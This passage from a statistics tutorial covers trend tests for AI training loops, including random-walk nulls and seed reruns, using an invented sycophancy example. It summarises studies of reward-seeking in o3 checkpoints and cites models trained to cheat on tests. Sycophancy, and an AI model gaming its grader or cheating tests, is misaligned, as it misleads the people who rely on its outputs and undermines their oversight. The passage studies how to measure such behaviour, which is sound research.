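| One jump at round 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.01 |

Wrong weights lower the test's power but do not cause false positives if the researcher chooses them before seeing the scores. Someone who tries several sets of weights and reports the largest z needs a stricter threshold. Tukey's trend test takes the largest result from several planned sets and adjusts the p-value for having tried them all.

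Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing a shape for the trend. It finds the never-falling sequence closest to the data by averaging neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order until none remain. The test then measures how much better this sequence fits than a flat line. The invented scores never fall, so the fitted sequence is identical to the data, and the one-sided p-value is 0.014 if the replies are independent. An ordinary chi-squared test of whether the five shares differ, which ignores their order, gives 0.10. Specifying the direction in advance can therefore lower the p-value substantially, even without specifying the shape.

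### Graded scores on different prompts

When a judge rates replies on a scale instead of giving a yes or no, the Jonckheere-Terpstra test can compare the ratings without assuming they are normally distributed. It requires independent groups, so each round needs its own prompts. The researcher compares every pair of replies from different rounds, counts the pairs in which the later reply has the higher rating, and subtracts the number in which it has the lower one.

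Suppose a judge rates three replies per round, each to a different prompt:

| Round | Ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 35, 50 |
| 1 | 30, 45, 60 |
| 2 | 55, 70, 80 |

The later reply has the higher rating in 23 of the 27 pairs and the lower one in 4, so the statistic is 19. For N ratings in groups of size m, without ties, its variance is

( N²(2N + 3) − Σ m²(2m + 3) ) / 18

The variance here is 81, so the standard deviation is 9. After the usual correction of 1, z = 18/9 = 2.0 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. Three rounds can therefore give a significant result if the test uses the individual replies, but not if it uses only one score per round.

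With yes-or-no verdicts and equal numbers of replies, this test is practically the same as the Cochran-Armitage test. In the invented example, it compares 1.6 million pairs of replies and again gives a z of 2.70.

The Mann-Kendall test gives the same statistic when each time point has several observations and pairs from the same time point count as zero. Gilbert describes this extension and the simpler option of reducing each time point to one summary value, such as the median. The EPA prefers the summary if measurements from the same time point may be correlated. This concern applies to training loops because a chance event in training can shift all 400 replies in a round together.

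### Graded scores on the same prompts

Page's test suits a design in which every model answers the same prompts. It treats each prompt as a block and compares the rounds only within that block. For each prompt, the researcher ranks the five rounds from the lowest score to the highest, multiplies each rank by the round's place in the sequence and adds the products. Ratings of 30, 45, 40, 60 and 70 have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, which gives

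1×1 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×4 + 5×5 = 54

The total over all prompts is L. If the rounds do not differ, each prompt contributes 45 on average with a variance of 25, provided that no ratings are tied. For k prompts,

z = (L − 45k) / (5√k)

With five rounds and k prompts, the z statistic for Page's L equals 2√k times the average Spearman correlation between round and rating within a prompt. With 400 prompts, an average correlation of only 0.041 is enough for one-sided significance at the 5% level. L can be significant even when the trend on a typical prompt is very weak, so researchers should report the slope with it.

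Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, and the formula above then overstates the noise. Suppose the 400 prompts in the invented example divide as follows:

| Verdicts over the five rounds | Prompts | Contribution of each to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 268 | 0 |
| Four alike, one different | 72 | 2 |
| Three alike, two different | 60 | 3 |

The sum of 72 from the Cochran-Armitage calculation still measures the trend, but its variance now comes from shuffling the verdicts within each prompt. That variance is 72 × 2 + 60 × 3 = 324, so the standard deviation is 18 and z = 72/18 = 4.0. Page's test also gives z = 4.0 when its variance is corrected for ties, but only 1.8 without the correction.

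The null hypothesis of Page's test is that the models behave identically on every tested prompt, a narrower hypothesis than no change on average. In the earlier example with 30 prompts, sycophancy rose on 18 and fell on 12, but did not change on average over all possible prompts. Page's test gives a z of 2.2 for these data, which correctly indicates that the models differ on these prompts, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that sycophancy is rising in general.

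To generalise to other prompts, the researcher can calculate a slope for each prompt and use the spread of those slopes to estimate the noise. In the same example, the average slope is 2.0 points per round with a standard error of 1.8, so z is only 1.1. This method is usually the best replacement for the Cochran-Armitage test when a laboratory reuses its prompts. If the prompts include several wordings of one scenario, the laboratory should first average the slopes within each scenario.

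### Prompts or rounds as the unit

The tests give these results for the invented example:

| Test | Unit | Result | One-sided p | Chance included in the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mann-Kendall | Round | S = 10 | 0.0083 | Chance differences between rounds that do not carry over |
| Slope, error from scatter | Round | t = 7.2 | 0.003 | The same, if normally distributed |
| Cochran-Armitage | Reply | z = 2.70 | 0.0035 | Sampled answers and choice of prompts, with new prompts each round |
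| Jonckheere-Terpstra | Reply | z = 2.70 | 0.0035 | The same |
| Page, corrected for ties | Reply within a prompt | z = 4.0 | 0.00003 | Sampled answers to these prompts |

All five p-values are below 0.01, but the tests do not all address the same question. Tests that treat prompts or replies as the unit assess whether these particular five models differ in the predicted order, and more prompts make the answer more precise. To test whether the sequence has a direction beyond the ordinary variation between rounds, a researcher has to treat rounds as the unit and run more of them. Extra prompts help with this second question only until evaluation noise is small compared with the other variation.

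Treating a rise among the tested models as a trend in the loop can produce many false findings. Suppose a loop has no direction, but accidents of training make each round's true level vary around 20% with a standard deviation of about 2 points, independently of the other rounds. The laboratory tests each of the five models on 10,000 new prompts. The binomial standard error of each score is 0.4 points, but the scores' actual standard deviation is about 2.04 points. At the 5% level, a one-sided Cochran-Armitage test would find a rise in about 37% of such loops, whereas a one-sided Mann-Kendall test would find one in only 4.2%. The Cochran-Armitage result is correct for the five models, which do differ, but it is not evidence of where the loop is heading.

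*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial models, uses both units. It tested models from six families on dilemmas between values such as safety and respect for the user's autonomy. In the low-stakes dilemmas, the oldest Gemini model chose autonomy in 10 of 35 usable trials and the newest in 0 of 39. With trials as the unit, this is strong evidence that the two models differ.

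To test for a direction, Mitic and colleagues asked how often randomly ordering the versions within each family would produce trends as strong as those observed. Autonomy declined in five of the six families, with a p-value of 0.013. Combining families made such a small p-value possible. A family with two versions could never give a p-value below 1/2 by itself, because its two orders are equally likely under random ordering.

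Neither unit supports a claim about the recipe, because all five models come from one run. Studies that repeat their training can report the variation at each level. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) compares two designs of a small summarisation model, each trained with five seeds. One set of tests compares the designs on individual examples within each seed, using up to 11,490 examples per test. Another compares the averages for the five seeds, so it has five pairs of numbers regardless of how many examples go into each average.

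## Telling a directed shift from accumulated chance

Every trend test in the last section gave the invented example a p-value below 0.01, but none allowed for chance effects that carry over from one round to the next. In a training loop, these effects can accumulate and move the score far from its starting point, even when the recipe favours neither direction.

### Two null hypotheses

The exchangeable null says that the true level never changes, so the score at round r is a constant plus fresh noise:

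y_r = μ + e_r

The random-walk null says that each round starts where the last one ended and moves up or down by chance:

y_r = y_{r−1} + x_r

Under the random-walk null, the steps x_r are independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. An unbroken rise is much more likely under this null than under the exchangeable null, which makes all n! orderings of n different scores equally likely. Only one of those orderings rises throughout, so the probability under the exchangeable null is 1/n!. Under the random-walk null, all n − 1 steps must be positive, so the probability is 1/2^(n−1).

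| Measurements, including round 0 | Exchangeable null, 1/n! | Random-walk null, 1/2^(n−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.0014 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.00002 | 0.0078 |

The five scores in the invented example rise at every step. The chance of this is 1 in 120 under the exchangeable null but 1 in 16 under the random-walk null, where an unbroken fall is equally likely. A loop therefore needs at least six measurements before an unbroken rise is significant at the one-sided 5% level against a random walk.

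A random walk also causes false positives in tests that tolerate a reversal. With five scores, the Mann-Kendall test is positive for a rise if at most one of the ten pairs of rounds is in the wrong order. The probability of this is 1/24 under the exchangeable null, but 1/6 under a random walk whose steps all have the same distribution. Adding rounds makes the problem worse because a long walk wanders far from its start, and the one-sided false-positive rate eventually approaches 50%.

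*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how far apart runs of one training recipe can end up. Zhong trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The model rated its own replies from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and the rating was the reward. Zhong ran 30 seeds with each of two wordings of the rating question. All runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some final models claimed human-like feelings, one type sounded like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words.

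Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a loop with so little outside guidance probably drifts more than most. The project also shows a limit of the random-walk null. The untrained model denied having feelings every time, so its rate of claiming them could only rise. Near 0% or 100%, upward and downward steps are not equally likely, so undirected changes can shift the average across many runs.

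### Testing the steps

Under the random-walk null, the independent pieces of data are the steps between rounds, so a researcher can test whether their average is above zero. The steps in the invented example are 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 2.5 points:

- mean step: 7.0/4 = 1.75 points
- standard deviation of the steps: 1.5 points
- standard error of the mean: 1.5/√4 = 0.75 points
- t = 1.75/0.75 = 2.33 on 3 degrees of freedom, with a one-sided p-value of 0.051

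The 95% interval for the mean step runs from −0.6 to 4.1 points, which includes zero. For the same scores, the ordinary regression test of the slope gave a t of 7.2 and a p-value of 0.003. The regression test compares the slope with the scores' distances from a fitted line, which are often small in a short random walk because each score starts from the last one. The test on the steps compares the mean step with the variation between steps.

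This test assumes that the steps are normally distributed and have a constant typical size, but four steps are too few to confirm this. The result also depends on which rounds the laboratory measures. If it had measured only rounds 0, 2 and 4, the steps would be 4.0 and 3.0 points. With these steps, t would be 7 on 1 degree of freedom, and the p-value would fall to 0.045 even with less data. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which rounds to test.

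Another approach is to ask how large the random steps would have to be to explain the trend. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of the four steps, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If random steps have a standard deviation of σ, they give the slope a standard deviation of

σ × √(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.51σ

The comparison within prompts put the evaluation noise in the slope at 0.45 points. Adding the two variances gives:

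| Standard deviation of random steps (points) | Standard error of the slope | z for a slope of 1.8 | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 4.0 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.6 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.1 | 0.13 |

Random steps of about 2 points per round would therefore be enough to make the trend non-significant. More prompts would reduce only the 0.45 points of evaluation noise.

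### Random steps and evaluation noise together

Real scores contain both random steps and evaluation noise. If τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score, neighbouring observed steps have a correlation of

−τ² / (σ² + 2τ²)

Evaluation noise makes successive changes in score negatively correlated, because an error in the score they share raises one change and lowers the other. The correlation is zero in a pure random walk and −1/2 when there is only evaluation noise. As the share of noise grows, the probability that five measurements rise without a break by chance falls from 1/16 to 1/120. When the scores contain both a random walk and noise, a researcher who assumes a pure random walk overestimates this probability and is too cautious, while one who assumes exchangeable scores underestimates it and is not cautious enough.

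Evaluation noise also makes the t-test on the steps conservative. The test assumes the steps are independent, but their average depends only on the first and last scores, so the noise in the scores between them cancels. If evaluation noise were the only source of chance in a four-step loop, the test would overestimate the variance of the mean step fivefold on average.

The laboratory can try to estimate σ from this one run. The expected sample variance of the four steps is σ² + 2.5τ², where τ is the noise in each score. Resampling replies to the same prompts gave a τ of about 1.3 points, which contributes about 4.1 to this variance. The observed variance is only 1.5² = 2.25, so the best estimate of σ is zero. But with only four steps, the upper one-sided 95% limit for σ is almost 4 points, twice the value that would make the trend non-significant. The run shows no sign of accumulated chance,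 but there could still be enough of it to explain the whole rise. Repeated runs would measure this variation directly.

### Pulls and persistent directions

Some loops pull behaviour back towards a resting level. A simple model of this is

y_r = m + φ(y_{r−1} − m) + x_r

where m is the resting level and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any deviation that survives a round. With φ = 1 there is no pull, and the scores form a random walk. With φ = 0 nothing carries over. If random steps have a standard deviation of 2 points, a random walk has a standard deviation of 4 points after four rounds and 8 after sixteen. With φ = 0.5, it never exceeds 2.3 points. For a loop that starts near its resting level, the random-walk null therefore exaggerates what chance can do, especially over many rounds.

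A loop that starts far from its resting level should move toward it. If the model starts at 20%, the resting level is 28% and φ is 0.5, the expected levels are 20%, 24%, 26%, 27% and 27.5%. The recipe causes this rise, so rejecting either null is correct.

Chance can also give a run a lasting direction. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied 13 models and 10 training algorithms and found that the dominant part of the change in a model's weights evolves linearly throughout training and can be predicted accurately from early saved versions. Behaviour may be less regular than weights, but the result makes it doubtful that training steps are independent.

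If the steps within a run tend to point the same way, even the random-walk null underestimates how often an unbroken rise occurs by chance. Suppose the steps are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5 because they share a direction set by the seed. The probability of an unbroken rise over five measurements is then 1/5. In the extreme case, where the seed alone decides whether a run goes up or down, half of all runs rise at every round, however many rounds they have. No test on a single run can tell whether its direction comes from the seed or the recipe.

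Statisticians have corrections for correlated series, but these need more data than most loops provide. Coccia and Roshani (2022), in *New technological trajectories and research directions in Cloud Computing Technology, 2004-2021*, looked for growing research topics in 18 years of publications. They use a correction by Hamed and Rao, which multiplies the variance of the Mann-Kendall statistic S by

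1 + 2/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ (n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2)ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the correlation between the ranks of scores i rounds apart, after subtracting the estimated trend. For five scores this is 1 + 0.8ρ₁ + 0.2ρ₂. The laboratory would have to estimate ρ₁ from four pairs of scores and ρ₂ from three.

In the invented example, the estimates are ρ₁ = −0.8 and ρ₂ = 0.4, so the factor is 0.44. The correction would make the trend look stronger, lowering the normal-approximation p-value from 0.014 to 0.0004, because a line fitted to five points tends to leave them alternately above and below it, even when they come from a random walk. Researchers often correct only for correlations that are themselves significant. With five scores, that requires a correlation of almost 0.9, so the correction would usually change nothing.

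### Selection and drift

Population geneticists have a similar problem. A gene variant may spread because it helps its carriers, which is selection, or because its carriers leave more offspring by chance, which is drift. In the simplest model of drift, each generation of N genes is a random sample from the one before. If a variant has frequency p, the change in its frequency over the next generation has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N).

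The same formula applies to a loop if each round trains on N texts from the previous model and the new model exactly reproduces the share of sycophantic texts among them. At a share of 20%, the random step is 0.4 points with 10,000 texts. With 400 texts it is 2 points, which is enough to make the trend in the invented example non-significant. Other sources of randomness in training, such as the order of the data, can make the steps larger.

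The frequency increment test (Feder et al., 2014) checks a series of gene frequencies for selection. It divides each step by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the frequency before the step, because drift is strongest near 50%. If the time intervals are unequal, it also divides each step by the square root of its interval. It then applies a t-test to the scaled steps, so the researcher doesn't need to know N. For the invented example, t is 2.30 and the one-sided p-value is 0.052, almost the same as for the unscaled steps.

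The test shares the weaknesses of any t-test on a few steps. It also relies on a normal approximation that fails near 0% or 100%, and it can miss selection that changes direction, because opposing steps cancel out. In a training loop, a significant result would show a consistent direction within the run, but not whether the seed or the recipe determined that direction.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply another tool from biology, the Price equation, to reinforcement learning. Let s be the trait score of a reply, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that reply. The average trait level T then changes by

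ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term, the covariance, is positive when training favours replies that show the trait. The second term measures changes in the score of a given reply. It is zero when a fixed judge scores the trait from the text alone, because the same text always gets the same score. Suppose 20% of replies are sycophantic and a training step multiplies the probability of each of them by 1.1. The combined probability of the other replies must then be multiplied by 0.975, and the covariance is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

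Soubki and colleagues call the covariance the selection term, but the equation holds whatever caused the change. If the sycophantic replies in one batch happened to earn higher rewards by luck, the covariance would be positive too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives an equation that keeps the two causes apart:

Δπ = ηπf + ηπξ(data) + ξ(batch)

Here π is the probability of a reply, η is the learning rate, and f is the average push from the rewards over the training prompts. The two ξ terms are noise, one from the choice of prompts and the other from the batch. Only f would tend to push in the same direction again if training were rerun from the same starting point with another seed.

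One way to identify f is to change the link between trait and reward and see whether the trait changes accordingly. Soubki and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the condition. A control condition had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three seeds, and for a given seed, every condition used the same questions.

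Sycophancy was measured on 512 four-option questions as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when that answer had been suggested than when a different wrong answer had been. After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The effect stayed near zero in models trained with no suggestions or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information.

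This is much better evidence of direction than a steady rise in one run. If suggestion accuracy made no difference, the three conditions with the most accurate suggestions would be the top three in only 1 of 20 equally likely groupings. The pattern also matches the expected cause, because following suggestions earns reward when they are usually right.

A researcher can also compare the trait with others that the reward should not affect, much as geneticists use neutral genes to gauge drift. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on maths problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity over 20 updates and three seeds. Features initially correlated with high reward generally grew stronger, and those correlated with low reward grew weaker. Both groups mostly levelled off by steps 3 to 5. Five control features with almost no initial correlation with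 reward stayed close to their starting levels overall, although some moved temporarily. Their movements roughly indicate how much a feature changes when training does not consistently favour one direction.

### Reward-seeking during one run of o3

In their study of OpenAI's o3, Højmark and colleagues combine a trend in one run with comparisons of this kind. They took four saved versions of the model, from early to late in a run that trained its capabilities without safety training.

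To change a model's beliefs, researchers trained one copy on each of two sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used double quotation marks. Describing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model that tries to please users might infer that users share that preference.

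The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f)

R is the rate at which the model's code shows the feature f, and logit R is its log-odds. A positive gap means the model's behaviour agrees with the grader. On the log-odds scale, the gap in the promise-breaking test described earlier grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

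The main experiment used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, a fictional EU law. Combining the six possible pairs of authorities with three features of coding style and two directions of belief gave 36 fine-tuned models for each of the four saved versions, or 144 in all. Højmark and colleagues tested them on 14 coding evaluations.

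The gap, averaged over the evaluations, trended upwards in all three pairs that included the grader and stayed flat or changed comparatively little in the other three. For each grader pair, the estimated probability that the gap was larger in the late version than in the early one was 1.000, rounded to three decimal places.

The results differed between evaluations. On short Python tasks and the promise-breaking task, the gap rose nearly monotonically, and the probability of an increase from early to late was at least 0.99 for every grader pair. The other two evaluations discussed individually were a set of ethical dilemmas and a set of agentic programming exercises. On these, the gap grew clearly for some grader pairs, but for others the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The reason is unknown, but the models may have recalled the invented documents less often in those settings.

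Each evaluation's gap is based on about 1,800 replies, roughly 300 from each of six fine-tuned models. The error bars reflect the uncertainty from sampling these replies, but not how the results might have varied with other documents, another fine-tuning seed or another run of o3's training. The probability of 1.000 therefore applies only to these models. It is strong evidence that the late version sided with the grader more than the early one, on average over these tasks.

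The pairs without the grader help to explain the rise. If training had made o3 more responsive to every authority's rivals, or had shifted its coding style, the gaps in these pairs could have moved too. The pairs are weaker evidence against the possibility that later versions absorbed the documents better. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, Højmark and colleagues describe the gaps without the grader as near zero, and such gaps would stay near zero even if better absorption doubled them. They examined better absorption separately, along with the longer reasoning of later versions, and concluded that neither accounts for the rise.

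The comparison also cannot rule out that a chance event in this run changed the model's attitude to graders. All three rising gaps include the grader, so one such change would raise them together. If chance were equally likely to favour any of the four authorities, it would favour the grader in one run out of four. The number of evaluations does not help, because all 14 tested the same four versions. Even if a gap rose at every measurement, a random walk would do the same over four measurements with probability 1/8.

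Results from two other models offer some independent support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat on tests for reward. On one coding feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. This suggests that rewarding cheating makes models follow graders more. But o3's run was not designed to teach cheating, so these results do not show how often o3's training recipe would produce the same rise.

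### Why reward-seeking might spread

Theory can make a directed shift more plausible by predicting it before anyone sees the scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

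Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 environments. Each environment has its own trick that earns reward only there, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all of them. Training can reinforce each trick in 100 updates and the general strategy in all 1,000. With 100 environments, training can reinforce each trick in only 10 updates, but it can still reinforce the general strategy in all 1,000. The general strategy can therefore become more common than the tricks even if the model rarely used it at first.

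*Physics of RL* reached a similar prediction earlier with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to dominate by the end. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the diversity of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

The rise in o3 is consistent with this theory, but the theory can't be used to estimate how much runs of o3's recipe differ by chance. The o3 study also has no comparison run with less varied training. A direct test would train the same starting model on few and on many environments with equal computation, and repeat each version with several seeds. If the theory is right, the average gap in favour of the grader should grow more with many environments than with few.

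## Repeating the whole loop with new seeds

To find out whether a run's direction came from the recipe or the seed, a laboratory has to repeat the whole loop with new seeds and compare the runs.

### How far runs of one recipe differ

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three Greek-reasoning models that differed only in their seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The low-scoring model scored 35.6 on logic questions, where the others scored 56.2 and 54.0, and it left out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The differences between runs of this recipe may therefore come mainly from occasional failures rather than small deviations around an average.

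The same three models differed little on other measures. All three reasoned in Greek almost every time, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The length is better evidence of stability, because the rate of Greek reasoning was near its maximum and had little room to vary. A researcher therefore cannot infer how much sycophancy varies between runs from how much accuracy varies.

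*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports a similar spread for safety. The paper fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction data sets, with five seeds for each combination, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through one data set, the share ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. The models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.7, so this range includes prediction noise. That noise has a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points here and would typically spread five scores over less than 5 points, so the training seed probably contributed too. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed in all four combinations, though the size of the increase depended on the seed.

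Some recipes vary much less. Gkountouras and colleagues report that their training on majority answers varied by only 0.3 points over three independent runs. By contrast, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of a tool for finding interpretable features inside a model, and the choice of training seed changed which variant came first on 25 of 34 measures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises against borrowing an estimate of variation from another model or set of tasks, because the variation depends on the model, the tasks and the evaluation together.

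### Rerunning a loop that had amplified a trait

Unlike the studies above, which repeated a single stretch of training, Roe and colleagues repeated whole loops. Each loop began with a model they had given a trait, such as sycophancy, hopelessness or superstitious optimism. They searched for the smallest set of training examples that brought the trait to a chosen level.

In the restarted loops, whether a trait grew depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew in one model when the first set had 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40. With 26 examples in the first set, it fell to almost zero by the sixth round. The loops that trained on documents instead of chat replies were similarly sensitive, though traits rarely grew in them. In the main examples, traits grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

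Growth in the continual loops with preference training was much less sensitive to the settings. Roe and colleagues explain that every round pushes the model further from the original, so the changes compound. Testing many settings is a partial substitute for testing many seeds, because a chance result in one run is unlikely to recur under every setting. It is a weaker substitute if the runs share a first model, because any chance quirks in that model carry over to all of them.

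The direct test is to rerun loops in which a trait had grown, as Roe and colleagues did for their chat loops. Each case had ten reruns with the original trait-carrying model and ten with a retrained one, all with new seeds. Growth of at least 15 points recurred as follows:

| Trait | Original first model | Retrained first model |
|---|---|---|
| Mystical bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA shares | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
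| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted loop | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, weights carried forward | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

From the original run alone, a researcher could have reported a steady rise of well over 15 points for any of these loops. Most of those rises did not recur in the reruns. This is partly to be expected, because Roe and colleagues picked these loops for their growth.

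The counts for single cases leave a lot of uncertainty. In one case of superstitious optimism, none of the ten reruns with the original first model showed growth. If the true rate of growth is p, the chance of none in ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%, so the result is compatible with growth in a quarter of runs. In one case of sycophancy, five of ten reruns showed growth, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 81%. The overall rate of 25% describes none of the traits well, because hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 reruns (60%) and the other traits in 7 of 110 (6%).

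Retraining the first model almost eliminated the growth. This may be because the loop amplifies a trait only from a few lucky starting points, or because the retrained models never acquired the trait. Roe and colleagues favour the second explanation for hopelessness and sycophancy. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples moved the first model from the 5% to the 40% threshold, and two more examples took it past 80%. With such a steep response, a new seed could easily leave the trait near its ordinary level, with nothing for the loop to amplify.

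### What has to change between runs

If a claim is about what the loop does to a model that already has the trait, the reruns need to start from models that have it. If it covers the full recipe, including the step that instils the trait, the reruns need to repeat that step too. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) states that the run "must include every stochastic stage" that the compared methods repeat. Otherwise the comparison estimates a narrower quantity.

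The same work shows how much variation runs can miss when they share a training stage. It used 125 versions of the language model BERT, made from 25 pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance in scores on two tasks and 13% on a third. At 38%, five fine-tuned models that share one pretrained model have a design effect of 1 + 0.38 × 4 = 2.5, so they give about as much information about the full procedure as two independent runs.

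Repeated runs can also share generated data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies how a trait passes from a teacher model to another model through training data that never mention it. Each condition had five training seeds, but all five used the same generated data set. The confidence intervals therefore leave out how much the effect would vary between data sets from the same teacher. This omission would be worse in a multi-round loop, where each round affects the next mainly through the data it generates.

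At the invented laboratory, each new run starts from the same chat model and uses new seeds for every later step: generating replies, selecting training data, initialising the adapter and ordering the data. The laboratory keeps the starting model fixed because it wants to know what the loop does to that model. To generalise to other chat models, it would have to repeat the loop with several of them.

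### One slope per run

Suppose the laboratory runs the loop five more times and calculates the least-squares slope of each run. The six slopes, including the original run's, are 1.8, 0.9, −0.4, 1.2, 2.1 and 0.3 points per round.

These six numbers are the data for a claim about the recipe. The rounds within a run share their history, and the replies within a round come from one model, so neither can replace additional runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, follows this rule by averaging over the saved versions of each model before comparing seeds. It notes that its 200 test questions do not count as 200 training seeds.

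A t-test on the slopes uses the spread between runs as its measure of chance:

- mean slope: 5.9/6 = 0.98 points per round
- standard deviation between runs: 0.93 points
- standard error of the mean: 0.93/√6 = 0.38 points
- t = 0.98/0.38 = 2.58 on 5 degrees of freedom, with a two-sided p-value of 0.049

The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 1.96 points per round and barely excludes zero. The first run alone had a slope of 1.8 and p-values below 0.01 in every ordinary trend test. With six runs, the estimated slope is about half as large and the evidence is borderline. However, the new result applies to the recipe and not just to five saved models.

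The t-test assumes that the slopes are normally distributed, and six values are too few to confirm this. Occasional failures like the low-scoring Greek model would violate the assumption. The sign-flip test makes a weaker assumption, that if the recipe has no direction, a slope of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher keeps the six sizes, tries all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs and counts how many give a sum at least as large as the observed 5.9. The sum is 6.7 with all the slopes positive, 6.1 with only the 0.3 negative, and 5.9 with only the 0.4 negative. No other combination reaches 5.9, so the one-sided p-value is 3/64, or 0.047, and the two-sided value is 6/64, or 0.094.

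The sign test also ignores the sizes of the slopes, so it has less power. It gives a slope of −0.4 the same weight as one of 2.1. If upward and downward slopes are equally likely, the probability of at least five upward slopes in six is 7/64, or 0.11.

| Test | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| Sign test | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With results this close to the threshold, a researcher who chose the test after seeing the slopes could report either verdict.

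If the laboratory repeated the loop only because the first run looked striking, that run is not a fair sample of what the recipe does. The five new runs still have a positive mean slope of 0.82, but with a two-sided p-value of 0.12, they do not confirm the shift on their own.

None of these tests describes what the next run will do. If slopes are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for one new run is

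0.98 ± 2.57 × 0.93 × √(1 + 1/6)

or about −1.6 to 3.6 points per round. The recipe may well raise sycophancy on average and still lower it in a particular run. Someone deciding whether to use the recipe once may care more about this interval than about the mean.

To claim that the recipe produces an increase at every round, the laboratory can apply Berger's rule with runs as the unit, using a one-sided t-test across the six runs for each of the four steps.

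### Comparing two groups of runs

Runs are also the unit of analysis when a researcher compares training recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared six models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning with nine that had also gone through a second phase, which added ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7. Under the null hypothesis that the second phase makes no difference, any six of the fifteen scores could have belonged to the first group, which gives 5,005 possible groupings. A permutation test comparing the observed difference with the differences across all these groupings gave a p-value of 0.0008.

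That calculation assumes the fifteen models are interchangeable apart from the second phase, but they had also trained on different versions of the data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled the labels only among models with the same version, 16 arrangements remained. The observed one ranked second, so the p-value rose to 2/16, or 0.125. The result still leans towards an effect, but the lowest possible p-value was 1/16, so the restricted test had almost no chance of reaching significance.

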